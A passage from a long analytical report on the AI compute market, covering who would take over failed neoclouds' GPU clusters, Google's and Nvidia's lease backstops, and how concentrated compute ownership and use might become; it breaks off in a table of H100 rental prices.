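| Sovereign or infrastructure fund | None, unless it already lends or owns | Long-term income | Strong | It needs an operator and a reliable tenant |

The main customer has the best reason to keep a cluster running but often a weak claim on it. Ehsan points out that Meta is only the customer at Dalton; CoreWeave's group owes the debt. If the SPV failed, Meta would have no duty to repay the loan and no automatic right to the chips. It could buy them from the lenders, or keep paying rent and let someone else buy them.

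Microsoft has a stronger position at Nscale's site in Ward County, Texas. If Nscale becomes insolvent, Microsoft can step into the lease within 30 days, according to measuredai. The lease would give it the building and power, but it would still need a deal with whoever owned the roughly 104,000 GPUs Nscale plans to install there.

Lenders with a claim on the SPV can take it over without raising new money, but they need an operator. Another neocloud could run the cluster for a fee, even if it lacked the money to bid for it. Fluidstack already works in a similar way, managing more than 100,000 GPUs and leasing nearly all its space.

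Stronger neoclouds would want to buy capacity, especially if it came with power and customers. Fluidstack bought out TeraWulf's stake in their joint data center at Abernathy, Texas, in July 2026. Nebius had about $9.3 billion in cash at the end of March, but it is also building two large campuses of its own, and by autumn it was borrowing for 364 days at a time. In a credit shock, a neocloud would probably have to pay in shares, as CoreWeave tried to do when it bid for Core Scientific.

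SpaceX has more borrowing power and less need of a partner to run the machines. The main technical problem would be connecting a failed neocloud's cluster to its other data centers. *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) relays a Bloomberg report that SpaceX could not connect Colossus 1 well to its other sites because of delays in data transfer and mismatched chips. If SpaceX had this trouble with a cluster it built itself, it would probably have more with one built by another company. It could still run such a cluster separately and rent it out, as it did with Colossus 1.

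Funds already own large parts of the industry. In October 2024 Crusoe sold 92.3% of the joint venture that owns its Abilene campus in Texas to the real-estate arm of Blue Owl, an investment firm, and kept the development work. Mubadala, a sovereign fund of Abu Dhabi, co-led Crusoe's $1.375 billion fundraising a year later. Funds will also finance chips if a financially strong company backs the rent payments. A special-purpose vehicle is using about $35 billion of debt, led by Apollo, to buy Google-designed chips and lease them to Anthropic, and the chip company Broadcom is backstopping the senior notes. A failed neocloud's cluster would attract the same investors if it came with a customer like Meta, but they would see a cluster rented by the hour to startups as much riskier. A foreign state fund might also need government clearance to buy a cluster.

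### How Google would take over from Fluidstack

At Lake Mariner, Fluidstack rents from Akela, a subsidiary of TeraWulf. TeraWulf's *Form of Recognition Agreement* (2025) sets out what Google must do if Fluidstack stops paying:

1. The agreement takes effect when Fluidstack becomes insolvent or defaults on its rent. Akela must tell Google immediately.
2. Google has 30 days to check the facts and make a choice. It can pay the overdue rent and become the tenant, or it can let the lease end and pay a termination fee.
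3. Google may choose the fee only after the first six years of the lease, or if the equipment installed can use less than half of the building's agreed power. Otherwise it must take over the lease.
4. If it takes over the lease, the three companies have 15 days to sign the transfer. If they don't sign, the agreement treats them as having signed.
5. If it pays the fee, the money goes into an account agreed with Akela's lenders, and Google receives a share of Akela in return.

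measuredai describes the six-year duty to take over the lease without mentioning the exception for half-empty buildings. The exception could matter a lot in a credit shock, because a neocloud that loses its funding may have a finished building and few chips in it. Google could then pay the fee and decline the lease.

The earlier example of a 100-megawatt building shows what Google would get for its fee. The building cost $1 billion, and the landlord still owed $704 million when its tenant failed. Suppose the fee exactly repays that debt. Google gets a share of the landlord equal to the fee divided by the cost of developing the site, so it would own about 70% of a company with an empty building and no debt. In a credit shock, the building is still worth $1 billion, so Google's stake is worth the $704 million it paid. In a demand shock that halves the building's value, Google loses $352 million,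 while the lenders lose nothing because the fee has already repaid them.

Google can also postpone the choice if Fluidstack has missed its rent, as long as Fluidstack remains solvent. Google pays the rent in the meantime, and Akela must try to recover the money from Fluidstack and pass it on to Google. In effect, Google could lend Fluidstack its rent during a short credit squeeze.

The agreement specifies who rents the building but not who gets the chips, which may belong to Fluidstack, its lenders, its customers or Google. As tenant, Google would have considerable influence over whose machines stayed. It must offer up to 12 months of continued access to any customer that has equipment in the building and buys at least 200 megawatts of hosting from Fluidstack, but it need not offer this to smaller customers.

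A bankruptcy court could slow the transfer. If the Fluidstack company that holds the lease filed for Chapter 11, the automatic stay might stop Google and Akela from transferring the lease without the court's permission. Google would still owe the rent, because the agreement makes it liable even if no one signs the transfer. The dispute would therefore be about control of the building, and Akela's lenders would still be paid.

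According to TeraWulf's *Form 8-K* (2025), Google's backstop begins only when the lease does, after Akela has finished the building, so it doesn't cover an unfinished site. The filing also describes further agreements between Akela and unnamed "providers" that let the providers make good Fluidstack's defaults and, in some circumstances, take over the leases, so Google may not be the only company able to step in.

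### What Google received, and how much it has promised

In return for the first two backstops, TeraWulf gave Google warrants to buy about 41 million shares at one cent each. Google later raised its support to $3.2 billion and its potential stake to about 14% of TeraWulf, according to *TeraWulf to Expand AI Hosting Agreements With Fluidstack*, a notice from TeraWulf's law firm, Paul, Weiss. Until the backstop starts, Google pledges the warrants to the lenders financing construction, which gives the lenders some protection.

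Google's reward for supporting Fluidstack's lease at Barber Lake in Texas has a minimum value. Fluidstack rents the site from Cipher Mining (now Cipher Digital). According to Cipher's announcement, Google first agreed to support $1.4 billion of lease obligations. In November 2025 the companies added capacity and increased the termination fee that Google might have to pay. Cipher Mining's *Form 8-K* (2025) shows that Google has the right to buy about 24.2 million Cipher shares at one cent each. If those shares are worth less than $435 million just before Google can first buy them, Cipher must make up the difference in shares or cash.

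measuredai puts the enlarged backstop at $1.73 billion, so Google is due to receive at least a quarter of the most it might pay. That is a high price for a guarantee, and it suggests that Cipher could not have borrowed on similar terms without one. But the warrants would protect Google poorly in a demand shock. Cipher's shares would probably fall just as Google had to pay, and a Cipher in distress might be unable to make up the difference.

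Google also gains places to put TPUs, the AI chips it designs. Neoclouds that Nvidia has invested in have little reason to host a competing chip, measuredai argues, but Lake Mariner reportedly has TPUs. A takeover would therefore be more useful to Google than to a guarantor with no hardware of its own to install.

| Site | Landlord | Google's maximum backstop |
|---|---|---|
| Lake Mariner, New York | TeraWulf | $3.2bn |
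| Barber Lake, Texas | Cipher | $1.73bn |
| Abernathy, Texas | Joint venture, now wholly Fluidstack's | $1.3bn |
| New Lebanon | Meridian Arc, an investment vehicle of Coatue | About $7.8bn at its peak |
| River Bend | Hut 8 | All rent, with no disclosed limit |

The figures come from measuredai, and Paul, Weiss' *TeraWulf Expands Data Center Partnership With Fluidstack* gives the same sum for Abernathy. The first three equal the debt the landlords raised and are less than half of the rent due over the leases. Google has therefore protected the landlords' lenders more fully than the landlords' shareholders.

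Friedman's *FluidStack and the GPU Financing Problem* compares Google to the bond insurers that failed in the 2008 financial crisis. The insurers had guaranteed many deals that looked separate, but when house prices fell, the claims came in together. Friedman worries that a fall in AI demand would trigger hyperscalers' backstops together in the same way, and that nobody outside these companies can add up what they have promised.

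The argument about timing is convincing because all five backstops cover the same tenant, Fluidstack. The comparison with failed insurers is weaker, as Friedman largely accepts, because Google can afford to pay. The first four backstops total about $14 billion, roughly what Google spends in 15 months on compute from SpaceX at the current $920 million a month. River Bend would add to the total, but even a demand shock that triggered every backstop would be more likely to leave Google with several spare data centers than to threaten its survival.

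Friedman notes that Fluidstack's clusters in Iceland have no disclosed backstop from a company like Google. If Fluidstack failed there, its lender, the Australian bank Macquarie, would have to find a buyer or an operator itself.

### How Nvidia could become a holder of compute

Nvidia has agreed to rent neoclouds' unsold capacity, cover a neocloud's rent on a building, and provide financial backing for the site where OpenAI will use Nvidia's chips. These commitments help Nvidia sell chips, but any of them could leave it paying for capacity it had expected others to use.

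The best-known agreement of the first kind is Nvidia's with CoreWeave. CoreWeave disclosed in September 2025 that Nvidia would buy any capacity not sold to other customers through 2032, in an order worth $6.3 billion. Nvidia therefore pays when capacity is idle, not when CoreWeave defaults. A credit shock could bankrupt CoreWeave while every chip was rented, leaving Nvidia nothing to buy. In a demand shock, customers would leave chips idle, and Nvidia would have to pay for the unused capacity.

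The $6.3 billion order would cover only a small part of CoreWeave's business. Spread over six and a half years, it comes to less than $1 billion a year, or about 7% of CoreWeave's revenue at the pace of the third quarter of 2026. In its largest agreement with Lambda, Nvidia is paying $1.3 billion over four years for 10,000 GPUs, or $3.71 per GPU-hour. At that price, the CoreWeave order would rent about 30,000 GPUs for the full six and a half years.

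If CoreWeave went bankrupt, its agreement with Nvidia might still help a buyer. CoreWeave could ask the court to transfer the agreement along with the clusters, and a buyer would pay more for the chips because Nvidia would have to rent any that nobody else did. But someone would have to keep the chips running, since Nvidia presumably owes nothing for machines that don't work.

At the Ward County site, Nvidia guaranteed up to $860.3 million of Nscale's rent for the first five years. Nvidia received warrants in Nscale in exchange for the guarantee and $60 million in cash. Microsoft may take over the lease but doesn't have to, while Nvidia must pay if nobody else does. In a credit shock, Microsoft would probably want the site, and Nvidia would pay little. In a demand shock, Microsoft could decline to take over the lease, and Nvidia would pay the landlord.

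The campus in Pike County, Ohio, is much larger. SB Energy, a SoftBank company, will build and own it, and OpenAI will be the customer. According to Latham & Watkins (2026), the law firm that advised Nvidia, Nvidia has itself secured land, power and building shells there for its hardware. Nvidia also agreed to invest $1.5 billion in SB Energy, according to the Reuters report *Nvidia to provide up to $105 billion guarantee* (Rooprai and Bautzer, 2026).

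Nvidia limited its guarantee to $105 billion after considering about $250 billion, according to Fortune's *OpenAI data center deal with Nvidia comes in $145 billion lower* (2026). Reports differ about what the guarantee covers. Axios' *OpenAI announces massive data center in Ohio with Nvidia guarantee* (2026), citing Nvidia's filing, says it covers "conditional lease and power payment obligations" to SB Energy. Dina's *Nvidia's $105bn Ohio guarantee covers buildings, not OpenAI* (2026) says it covers the data centers' value but not OpenAI's rent.

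Both descriptions could be right if Nvidia has to pay only what SB Energy cannot recover from another tenant, though that is a guess about the contract. The $105 billion is consistent with the cost of the buildings alone. For the campus's planned 8 gigawatts of computing capacity, it works out to about $13 million per megawatt, between the roughly $10 million and $16 million per megawatt at the Applied Digital and TeraWulf buildings compared earlier. It would not also pay for the chips.

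The first 4.25 gigawatts should start operating in phases from 2028, according to Outlook Business' *Nvidia backs OpenAI's Ohio data centre*. A failure in 2027 would therefore probably stop construction before Nvidia had a working data center to take over. Once the site is operating, Nvidia could end up holding compute if OpenAI stopped paying and no other customer wanted the site at the old price. Nvidia would owe payments on the buildings and the power, and it could recover some of that money only if somebody used them. It is the campus's exclusive chip supplier, so it could install its own chips, or keep those already there, and rent them out.

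Nvidia could take over a failed cloud's site more cheaply than anyone else because it gets chips at manufacturing cost, which is far below the price its customers pay. It could also use some of the capacity for its own research. But if it rented out chips, it would compete with the neoclouds that buy from it, and lower rents would leave them less to spend on the next generation of chips. Nvidia would therefore have good reason to pass the site to a hyperscaler or an AI developer, even at a loss.

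The Information's *Neocloud Shakeout Looms, and Nvidia Has a Lot to Lose* asks how many neoclouds, or young AI clouds, the market and Nvidia can support. Nvidia's disclosed promises to CoreWeave, Lambda and Nscale total less than $9 billion, excluding the newer GPU backstops that SemiAnalysis describes. In a credit shock, Nvidia could support many neoclouds if it chose to, since few of these promises would cost it much. In a demand shock, it would have to pay rent on old chips while selling fewer new ones.

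### Would hyperscalers and AI developers want more?

In 2026 there was plenty of evidence that companies such as Anthropic and Google would take over the capacity. Anthropic was so short of compute that it made Claude subscribers use up their limits faster at busy hours (Alderson 2026, *xAI is looking more like a datacentre REIT than a frontier lab*). It then rented compute from SpaceX, a direct competitor. Google designs its own chips and runs one of the world's largest clouds, yet it has agreed to rent from SpaceX until June 2029, and Musk says Google wants more.

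Hyperscalers already use much of the leveraged clouds' capacity. Microsoft accounted for about 67% of CoreWeave's revenue in 2025. Taking over a failed CoreWeave cluster could let Microsoft keep machines that already run its software, which is much easier than moving the work to an unfamiliar one. Meta's deal with Nebius, worth up to $27 billion, includes $12 billion of dedicated capacity and a $15 billion option tied to capacity that Nebius doesn't sell to others.

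The richest companies could afford these sums. Meta expects to spend $135 billion to $145 billion on capital projects in 2026, and buying the whole Dalton loan at face value would cost about 3% of that budget. CoreWeave's entire debt at the end of September was about a third of it.

But these budgets have strained the hyperscalers' free cash flow, the money left after capital spending. To buy used chips, they would have to cut other spending or borrow more. They might still buy in a credit shock, because a working cluster can replace one that would take two years to build. Tight cash flow would be more likely to deter them if investors were punishing every company for spending on AI, including the hyperscalers.

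Some of these companies may also prefer chips other than Nvidia's. Anthropic plans to use up to a million TPUs, and in April 2026 it agreed with Google and Broadcom on several more gigawatts of TPU capacity from 2027. A company that has adapted its software to TPUs gains less from a failed neocloud's Nvidia cluster. It could take the site and the power and leave the chips to the lenders.

Hyperscalers may have capacity to spare. In July 2026 Meta was in talks to lease $10 billion of data-center capacity to Anthropic, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic, Meta reportedly discussing $10B data center leasing deal* (2026). If the report is accurate, Anthropic wanted more compute and Meta might not have needed all of its own.

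Finally, a buyer can wait. Servers with four years of useful life left lose about 2% of their value a month with age, so a buyer who doesn't need the chips at once does better to wait if they expect prices to fall by more than 12% in six months. That was a reasonable expectation in autumn 2026, because rents had begun to fall and JPMorgan, as Parekh notes, expected shipments of new AI chips to rise by about 43% in 2027. A company that is turning away paying users loses revenue while it waits, so buyers tend to hold off together in a glut but not in a real shortage of compute.

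### Did Anthropic hand back 50,000 chips?

Anthropic's reported return of H200s to SpaceX is the closest thing to a test of whether a large AI developer still wants older chips. The report is credible but rests on one source, a note that SemiAnalysis sent to clients in late November. SpaceX资讯, 自由時報 and 钛媒体's *SpaceX被曝下调Blackwell芯片租金最高约35%，并低价转租Anthropic退还的H200芯片* all rely on it. Two of them write that Anthropic has decided not to renew its lease, while 凤凰网 writes only that it "may" not. Neither Anthropic nor SpaceX seems to have confirmed the decision publicly.

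"Return" is also a slightly misleading word for letting a lease run out. Nothing in the reports suggests that Anthropic broke a contract or switched off chips it was still paying for.

Musk claims that Anthropic wants to rent more from SpaceX, but Anthropic could do that and still give up the H200s if it wanted newer chips. He also has an obvious interest in saying so, because Anthropic supplied almost a third of SpaceX's revenue in the third quarter of 2026.

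At the $5 an hour that SpaceX is asking for each chip, the cluster's 50,000 H200s would bring in about $180 million a month, about 6% of what Anthropic was due to pay SpaceX each month from December. Anthropic was meanwhile committing to new hardware. Its $35 billion agreement with Lambda is for Nvidia chips at a Texas data center of about 350 megawatts that Hut 8 is developing, according to Slashdot's *Anthropic Signs $35 Billion Cloud Deal With Nvidia-Backed Lambda* (2026).

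So Anthropic most likely still wanted compute but had become choosier about which chips it paid for. That would be bad news for lenders to neoclouds with older GPUs. Anthropic had been rationing usage a few months earlier, yet it apparently preferred to give up a large cluster of H200s, a chip barely two years old. Its reasons are not public, though. SpaceX may have asked too much for a renewal, or the cluster may not have suited Anthropic's work well.

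### The likely buyers in each kind of shock

These predictions are inferences from the contracts and incentives above:

| Capacity | Credit shock | Demand shock |
|---|---|---|
| Finished cluster with a strong customer | The customer stays, and a fund, a hyperscaler or the lenders own the chips | The customer stays until its contract ends, then the lenders hold the chips |
| Finished cluster of new chips rented to startups | SpaceX, an AI developer or a hyperscaler | Lenders with a hired operator |
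| Finished cluster of older chips | A stronger neocloud or smaller buyers, at a discount | Lenders, for as long as rent covers running costs |
| Fluidstack buildings with a Google backstop | Google, or Google as part-owner if the building is half empty | The same, with Google taking most of the loss |
| Capacity that Nvidia has promised to rent | Other customers, so Nvidia pays little | Nvidia, up to the limits of its promises |
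| Unfinished sites with power on the way | Hyperscalers and AI developers, renting directly from landlords | Probably nobody for some time |

The first row is the safest prediction, because take-or-pay contracts give both the customer and the lenders good reason to keep the arrangement going. That outcome requires only a competent operator. The prediction that richer companies would buy newer clusters in a credit shock is also fairly safe. EconoTimes' *Musk Says Large, High-Speed GPU Cluster Rents Rise* reports that in late 2026 Musk, who was both renting out such clusters and looking for more, still described well-connected groups of 1,024 or more GPUs as hard to find even at a premium.

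It is harder to say which rich company would buy. A hyperscaler would have to weigh the purchase against its own building plans and a possible merger review. SpaceX has been quicker to make deals, but it would be less eager to take on more chips if Anthropic left in 2027. A fund might outbid both for a cluster with a long contract, because it can accept a lower return and doesn't need the chips to match its other machines.

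In a demand shock, SpaceX could change from a buyer into a seller. If Anthropic left, SpaceX could have far more chips to re-let than any failed neocloud. Lenders looking for tenants would then compete with SpaceX, and with Nvidia and Google if those companies had taken over capacity they didn't need.

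## How much more concentrated would compute become?

If hyperscalers ended up with every chip that neoclouds own, their share of the world's AI compute would rise from about 71% to roughly 84%. Who uses the compute would change less than who owns it, because hyperscalers and the largest AI developers already rent much of what neoclouds own.

The companies that own most of the chips may not be the ones that use most of them or decide who gets capacity next. At Dalton, a CoreWeave subsidiary owns the chips, Meta uses them, and lenders let the project go ahead because they trusted Meta to pay.

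### Who owned the chips at the end of 2025?

The research group Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the compute it tracks at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. It measures compute in H100-equivalents, which count each AI chip as a number of Nvidia H100s based on its top speed in 8-bit arithmetic. The world total was about 20 million. Google alone had around 5 million, or 25%, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), and Chinese companies had just over 5%.

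Few companies publish how many chips they own, so Epoch starts with how many the chip makers sold. It counts chips designed by Google and Amazon as owned by the company that designed them. Nvidia says its largest cloud customers account for about half of its data-center revenue, and Epoch divides that half among them using their capital spending and analysts' estimates.

The results are approximate. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) gives a 90% range for Google of 4.25 million to 5.85 million H100-equivalents. In April, Epoch AI (2026) corrected an error that had added about a million H100-equivalents to the "Other" category. An error of that size could move the hyperscalers' share by about three percentage points. Epoch also credits a data center held by a joint venture or SPV to the technology company that controls it, so a change of legal owner after a default might not show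 up in its figures.

The neoclouds' share is harder to estimate. Epoch AI puts CoreWeave at about 852,000 H100-equivalents, or 4% of the world total, and SpaceX's xAI at about 3%. That leaves roughly 17% for everyone else, including other neoclouds, research laboratories, and companies that buy chips for themselves. Epoch thinks neoclouds may own most of the Nvidia chips in this group. If they own half of the 17%, neoclouds including CoreWeave have about 13% of the world's compute.

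That could be too high. CoreWeave has cited an outside estimate that it is larger than the next 15 American and European neoclouds combined. If that is right, and if neoclouds elsewhere are small, the total is closer to 8%. Some of the 17% may also be in China, since Epoch estimates that smugglers moved between 300,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents there in 2024 and 2025.

Epoch doesn't seem to have published an ownership share for any date in 2026, but Nvidia's sales give some idea of the trend. Hyperscalers bought $48.7 billion of the $89 billion of data-center products that Nvidia sold in the quarter to July, according to S&P Global (2026). In the next quarter they bought $60.1 billion of $107.6 billion, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). Their share was about 55% in both quarters, compared with slightly over 50% in the quarter to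 January.

Hyperscalers also get nearly all of the chips that Google and Amazon design. If Nvidia still supplied about two-thirds of new compute, as it had up to 2025, hyperscalers received about 68% of the total. So their share of all chips probably stayed close to 70% in 2026. It may have fallen slightly, because an investment vehicle is now buying large numbers of Google-designed chips to lease to Anthropic.

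### What if hyperscalers absorbed the neoclouds' chips?

Economists often measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which is the sum of the squares of every company's percentage market share. The index is 10,000 when one company has the whole market and 1,000 when ten companies have equal shares. When one company buys another, the index rises by twice the product of their shares. If an owner with 25% of the chips buys one with 3%, the index rises by 150 points. If the buyer has only 6%, it rises by 36 points, so the increase in concentration depends heavily on who buys.

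Applying the index to compute requires some assumptions. Google has 25% of compute and Meta about 11%. Suppose that Microsoft has 16%, Amazon 13% and Oracle 6%, so that these five companies have 71% together. SpaceX has 3%, CoreWeave has 4%, and nine other neoclouds have 1% each. Five Chinese companies also have 1% each, and the remaining 8% belongs to owners too small to affect the result. The index is then about 1,250.

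| Who gets the neoclouds' 13% | Hyperscalers' share | Index |
|---|---|---|
| The neoclouds keep it, or similar companies replace them | 71% | 1,250 |
| SpaceX gets all of it | 71% | 1,470 |
| Hyperscalers get half, in proportion to their size | 77.5% | 1,460 |
| Hyperscalers get all of it, in proportion to their size | 84% | 1,700 |
| Google gets all of it | 84% | 2,040 |

If neoclouds own only 8% of the world's compute, hyperscalers that absorbed all of it would have 79%. Uncertainty about Google's share affects the results as much as the choice of scenario does. That share could plausibly be 21% to 29%, and the index changes by 400 points between the two ends of that range. The direction of these results is therefore more reliable than their size.

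The scenarios in which hyperscalers get all the neoclouds' chips are extreme, because every neocloud would have to fail and hyperscalers would have to outbid SpaceX, investment funds and the lenders. If only CoreWeave failed and Microsoft bought all its chips, the hyperscalers' share would rise to 75% and the index would rise by 128 points. By comparison, the hyperscalers' share rose by eight percentage points between early 2024 and the end of 2025, when no large neocloud failed.

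A hyperscaler that buys a used cluster may also order fewer new chips. In a credit shock, Nvidia can sell everything it makes, so other customers would get the chips the hyperscaler no longer wanted. The hyperscaler's share of compute would rise by less than the cluster alone would add, and possibly hardly at all.

### Why would use change less than ownership?

OpenAI and Anthropic own very few chips but are among the largest users of compute. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives these estimates for December 2025, in H100-equivalents:

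| Developer | Compute used | 90% range | Main owners of the chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74m | 1.25m–2.19m | Microsoft, Oracle, CoreWeave |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58m | 1.01m–2.55m | Google |
| Anthropic | 1.19m | 0.84m–1.72m | Amazon, Google |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00m | 0.61m–1.64m | Meta |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62m | 0.55m–0.70m | SpaceX |

The five developers together used about 6.1 million H100-equivalents. About 20 million had been sold by then, but not all were running, because installation takes time. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts the working total at about 16 million if chips take one quarter to install and 12 million if they take two. The five used about 38% of working compute in the first case and 51% in the second. Epoch's best guess was that they used less than half. The rest ran smaller developers' models, the systems that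 choose posts and ads on social media, and many other kinds of AI.

A change of owner would affect these figures only if it changed who used the chips. CoreWeave's two largest customers supplied 45% and 20% of its revenue in the first quarter of 2026, and Epoch is almost certain that they were Microsoft and OpenAI. If their share of CoreWeave's chips matched their share of its revenue, they were using about 550,000 of its 852,000 H100-equivalents. If Microsoft bought the clusters it was already renting, its share of ownership would rise by about two percentage points, but the chips' users would stay the same.

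Other large neoclouds have similar customers. Nscale has committed 200,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips to Microsoft, according to Air Street Press' *State of AI Report Compute Index 2026* (2026), though most are not yet running. Contrary Research says companies sell compute mainly through long take-or-pay contracts.

If two-thirds of all neocloud capacity already serves customers like these, as at CoreWeave, and the five developers took over the remaining third after a wave of failures, their share of working compute would rise from 38% to about 43%. The figure could be higher, because small neoclouds probably rent a larger share of their chips to startups than CoreWeave does.

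The largest developers are likely to gain share much faster than this through ordinary growth. Epoch estimates that OpenAI's compute roughly quadrupled in 2025, while the world's stock tripled. In Epoch's simple illustration, if OpenAI and Anthropic started with 20% of the world's compute and both growth rates continued, they would have 40% after two and a half years and about 80% after five. Epoch expects the two companies to keep growing faster than the industry, but it doesn't offer these figures as a forecast.

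Contracts also protect existing users only until they expire. If Microsoft bought a cluster that OpenAI was renting, OpenAI could stay until its contract ended, but Microsoft could then keep the chips for its own products. A neocloud would have to rent them out again, so OpenAI could bid for them. Concentrated ownership can therefore lead to concentrated use a few years later.

### Who would decide where the next chips go?

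The stock of chips is growing so fast that new orders soon matter more than old clusters. Suppose the world's stock triples in the year after a wave of neocloud failures, as it did in 2025. Hyperscalers would normally get 68% of the new chips, and neoclouds 13%:

| After one year | Hyperscalers' share of all chips |
|---|---|
| No neocloud fails | 69% |
| Hyperscalers absorb the old neocloud chips, but new neoclouds buy as before | 73% |
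| Hyperscalers absorb no old chips, but get all the new chips that neoclouds would have bought | 78% |
| Hyperscalers get both | 82% |

If hyperscalers took over the neoclouds' future orders, their share of compute would rise by nearly nine percentage points, about twice as much as if they took over all the neoclouds' existing chips. In a credit shock, ownership would therefore depend more on lenders' willingness to fund new neoclouds than on the auction of failed neoclouds' chips. In a demand shock, companies would buy fewer new chips, so old chips would make up a large part of the total for longer, but hyperscalers would also have less reason to buy the old chips.

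Nvidia has more influence over future orders than any other single company. It decides which customers get its newest chips first, and neoclouds have benefited. CoreWeave and Nebius are two of the five cloud providers Nvidia named as early users of its Vera Rubin systems. In August, Nvidia also announced plans with Apollo, BlackRock, Blackstone, Brookfield, Goldman Sachs and KKR for financing platforms meant to raise more than $500 billion of outside money for AI infrastructure (NVIDIA, 2026). The plans still depended on final agreements, but if they go ahead, they could replace much of the money that bond investors stopped lending to neoclouds in the autumn.

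Nvidia has good reason to keep neoclouds in business. Google and Amazon design their own chips, so a market with only a few hyperscale buyers would leave Nvidia selling mostly to its competitors. Its finance chief, Colette Kress, told investors in August that customers other than hyperscalers would make up roughly half of its data-center business, and presented this as a strength (Estrada, 2026, *Nvidia CFO says about half of its data center business...*). Nvidia's support could therefore keep ownership of compute spread among many companies in a credit shock, but those companies would depend on Nvidia for money as well as chips.

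AI developers have some of this power too, because they can reserve capacity years ahead. Air Street Press reports that by July 2026 OpenAI had contracts for 26 gigawatts and Anthropic for 6, counting only deals whose size in gigawatts is public. OpenAI was using 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025. Most of the 26 gigawatts has not been built, and some may never be, but these developers can still determine which neocloud gets to build by signing a contract with it.

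Hyperscalers decide how to divide their compute between customers and their own products. Google said about half of the computing capacity it used for machine learning in 2025 went to its cloud business, which rents out chips and sells access to Google's Gemini models. In a shortage, these choices can leave other customers with very little. The investment firm Activant Capital's *Neoclouds and the New Economics of AI Compute* (2026) reports that by late 2023 Microsoft was sending a significant share of its newest H100s to OpenAI. Hyperscalers couldn't add GPUs fast enough for everyone else, and neoclouds grew by serving the customers left waiting.

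No standard index measures this kind of power, because the companies hold different parts of it. A credit shock would probably concentrate this power more than it would concentrate ownership of chips. Many neoclouds could keep their existing chips, but only those that Nvidia, a hyperscaler or a large developer agreed to support could afford new ones.

### What would AI developers lose without neoclouds?

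Neoclouds let an AI developer rent compute from a company that isn't also trying to build a better model. Epoch AI notes that the four largest hyperscalers all have divisions working on large AI models, although Google's and Meta's appear to be much more advanced than Microsoft's and Amazon's. Oracle is the only one of the five hyperscalers without such a division. If the other four absorbed the neoclouds, the share of the world's compute owned by companies that aren't developing competing models would fall from about 19% to Oracle's 6%, on the shares assumed above. The concentration index doesn't reflect this change because it treats all owners alike.

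An alternative supplier is valuable even to a customer that never uses it. Suppose an AI developer needs 100,000 chips. A hyperscaler would accept $6 an hour per chip, a neocloud $7, and the next supplier $8. While the neocloud is in business, the hyperscaler can't charge much more than $7. If the neocloud fails, the hyperscaler can charge almost $8, which would cost the developer up to $876 million more a year.

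A supplier that is also a competitor could do other kinds of harm. It could refuse to renew a lease just before an important training run, or give its own researchers the newest chips. It might also learn the size of a customer's next model from the customer's orders. Contracts can forbid some of this, but they can't easily force a supplier to offer more capacity after the contract expires.

So far, competition hasn't stopped these companies from renting to each other. Anthropic rents from Google and SpaceX, Google rents from SpaceX, and Meta has rented from Google. At the end of 2025, Anthropic got most of its compute from Amazon and Google, and it only added CoreWeave in April 2026. So it became a leading developer while relying on two hyperscalers, one of them a direct competitor. Large developers would probably still get chips if neoclouds disappeared, but on worse terms.

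Developers' bargaining position also depends on the kind of shock. In a credit shock, compute is scarce, so a supplier with chips can choose its customers, and losing an independent seller hurts developers. In a demand shock, hyperscalers would have spare capacity and compete to fill it, so losing the neoclouds would do much less harm to a developer that could still pay its bills.

Neoclouds are not fully independent either. Google guarantees rent for several of Fluidstack's sites, and Nvidia is a supplier, customer and guarantor of other neoclouds. A neocloud that has promised all its chips to Microsoft for several years also can't serve a developer who needs capacity now. The most useful alternatives are providers with chips to rent or the money to build more, and a credit shock would first remove those with the money to build.

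### Could failures make compute less concentrated?

Neocloud failures could spread ownership more widely, but that would barely lower the index. In the example above, neoclouds contribute only about 25 of the 1,250 points, because each is small. Dividing CoreWeave's chips equally among 20 buyers would lower the index by about 15 points, whereas selling them all to Google would raise it by 200.

A failed neocloud might also survive with less debt. If its lenders swapped their loans for shares in Chapter 11, the company could keep its chips and customers, and ownership of compute would not become more concentrated. The company might become a stronger competitor, since it could charge lower prices without missing debt payments. Such a restructuring is most likely in a credit shock.

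The use of compute could spread out more than its ownership. Microsoft was using about 380,000 of CoreWeave's H100-equivalents, if its share of CoreWeave's revenue in early 2026 is a good guide. That was roughly 2.4% of the world's working compute, and more than half of what SpaceXAI used. If Microsoft let those contracts expire in a demand shock, lenders that had taken over the clusters could rent them to hundreds of smaller customers.

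In a credit shock, lenders would be less likely to rent chips to a wide range of customers. They could probably find one creditworthy company to take a whole cluster for several years, which is safer and takes less work than serving hundreds of startups. The chips would then go to the few companies that already used most of the neoclouds' capacity.

Wider use after a demand shock might also be temporary. Lenders want their money back and have little reason to replace aging chips. Small customers could buy cheap compute until the clusters wore out, but they would then depend on companies that could still afford to build new ones.

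## What would it mean for small labs, startups and university researchers?

Small customers have less protection than Microsoft or Meta, which lenders to a failed neocloud would want to keep. They usually rent for hours or months, so a new owner can soon drop them, and few can afford to pay for a year in advance. A credit shock would probably make short rentals scarcer and more expensive. A demand shock would make them cheaper, but many startups would lose their own funding at the same time.

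### How small users get compute now

Small teams often rent GPUs by the minute or hour from a neocloud, a hyperscaler or a marketplace, which is a website listing machines owned by many companies. Spot capacity costs less, but the provider can take it back mid-job. Stevens (2026), in *Neocloud demand shifts as AI startups prioritize burst capacity*, reports that startups such as LlamaIndex, which makes software for AI applications, want extra machines at short notice.

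For longer projects, a team can reserve a cluster. Nanos, Nishball and Shen (2025) looked for rental terms from one month to three years when they rated GPU clouds in *ClusterMAX™ 2.0*. Some users told them that renting a single machine through certain marketplaces was like "Russian Roulette", because the drivers, network or storage might not work.

H100 prices in the second half of 2026 varied widely, according to Spheron's *NVIDIA H100 GPU Price 2026* (2026). Spheron runs a marketplace and competes with the other companies in its list, but it took their figures from published rates:

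| Provider | Price per H100-hour | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Runpod | $2.89 to $3.99 | Depends on the version of the chip |
| Spheron | $4.20, or $2.20 for spot | One GPU or more |
| Lambda | $4.29 for one GPU, $3.99 each for eight | The faster version of the H100 |
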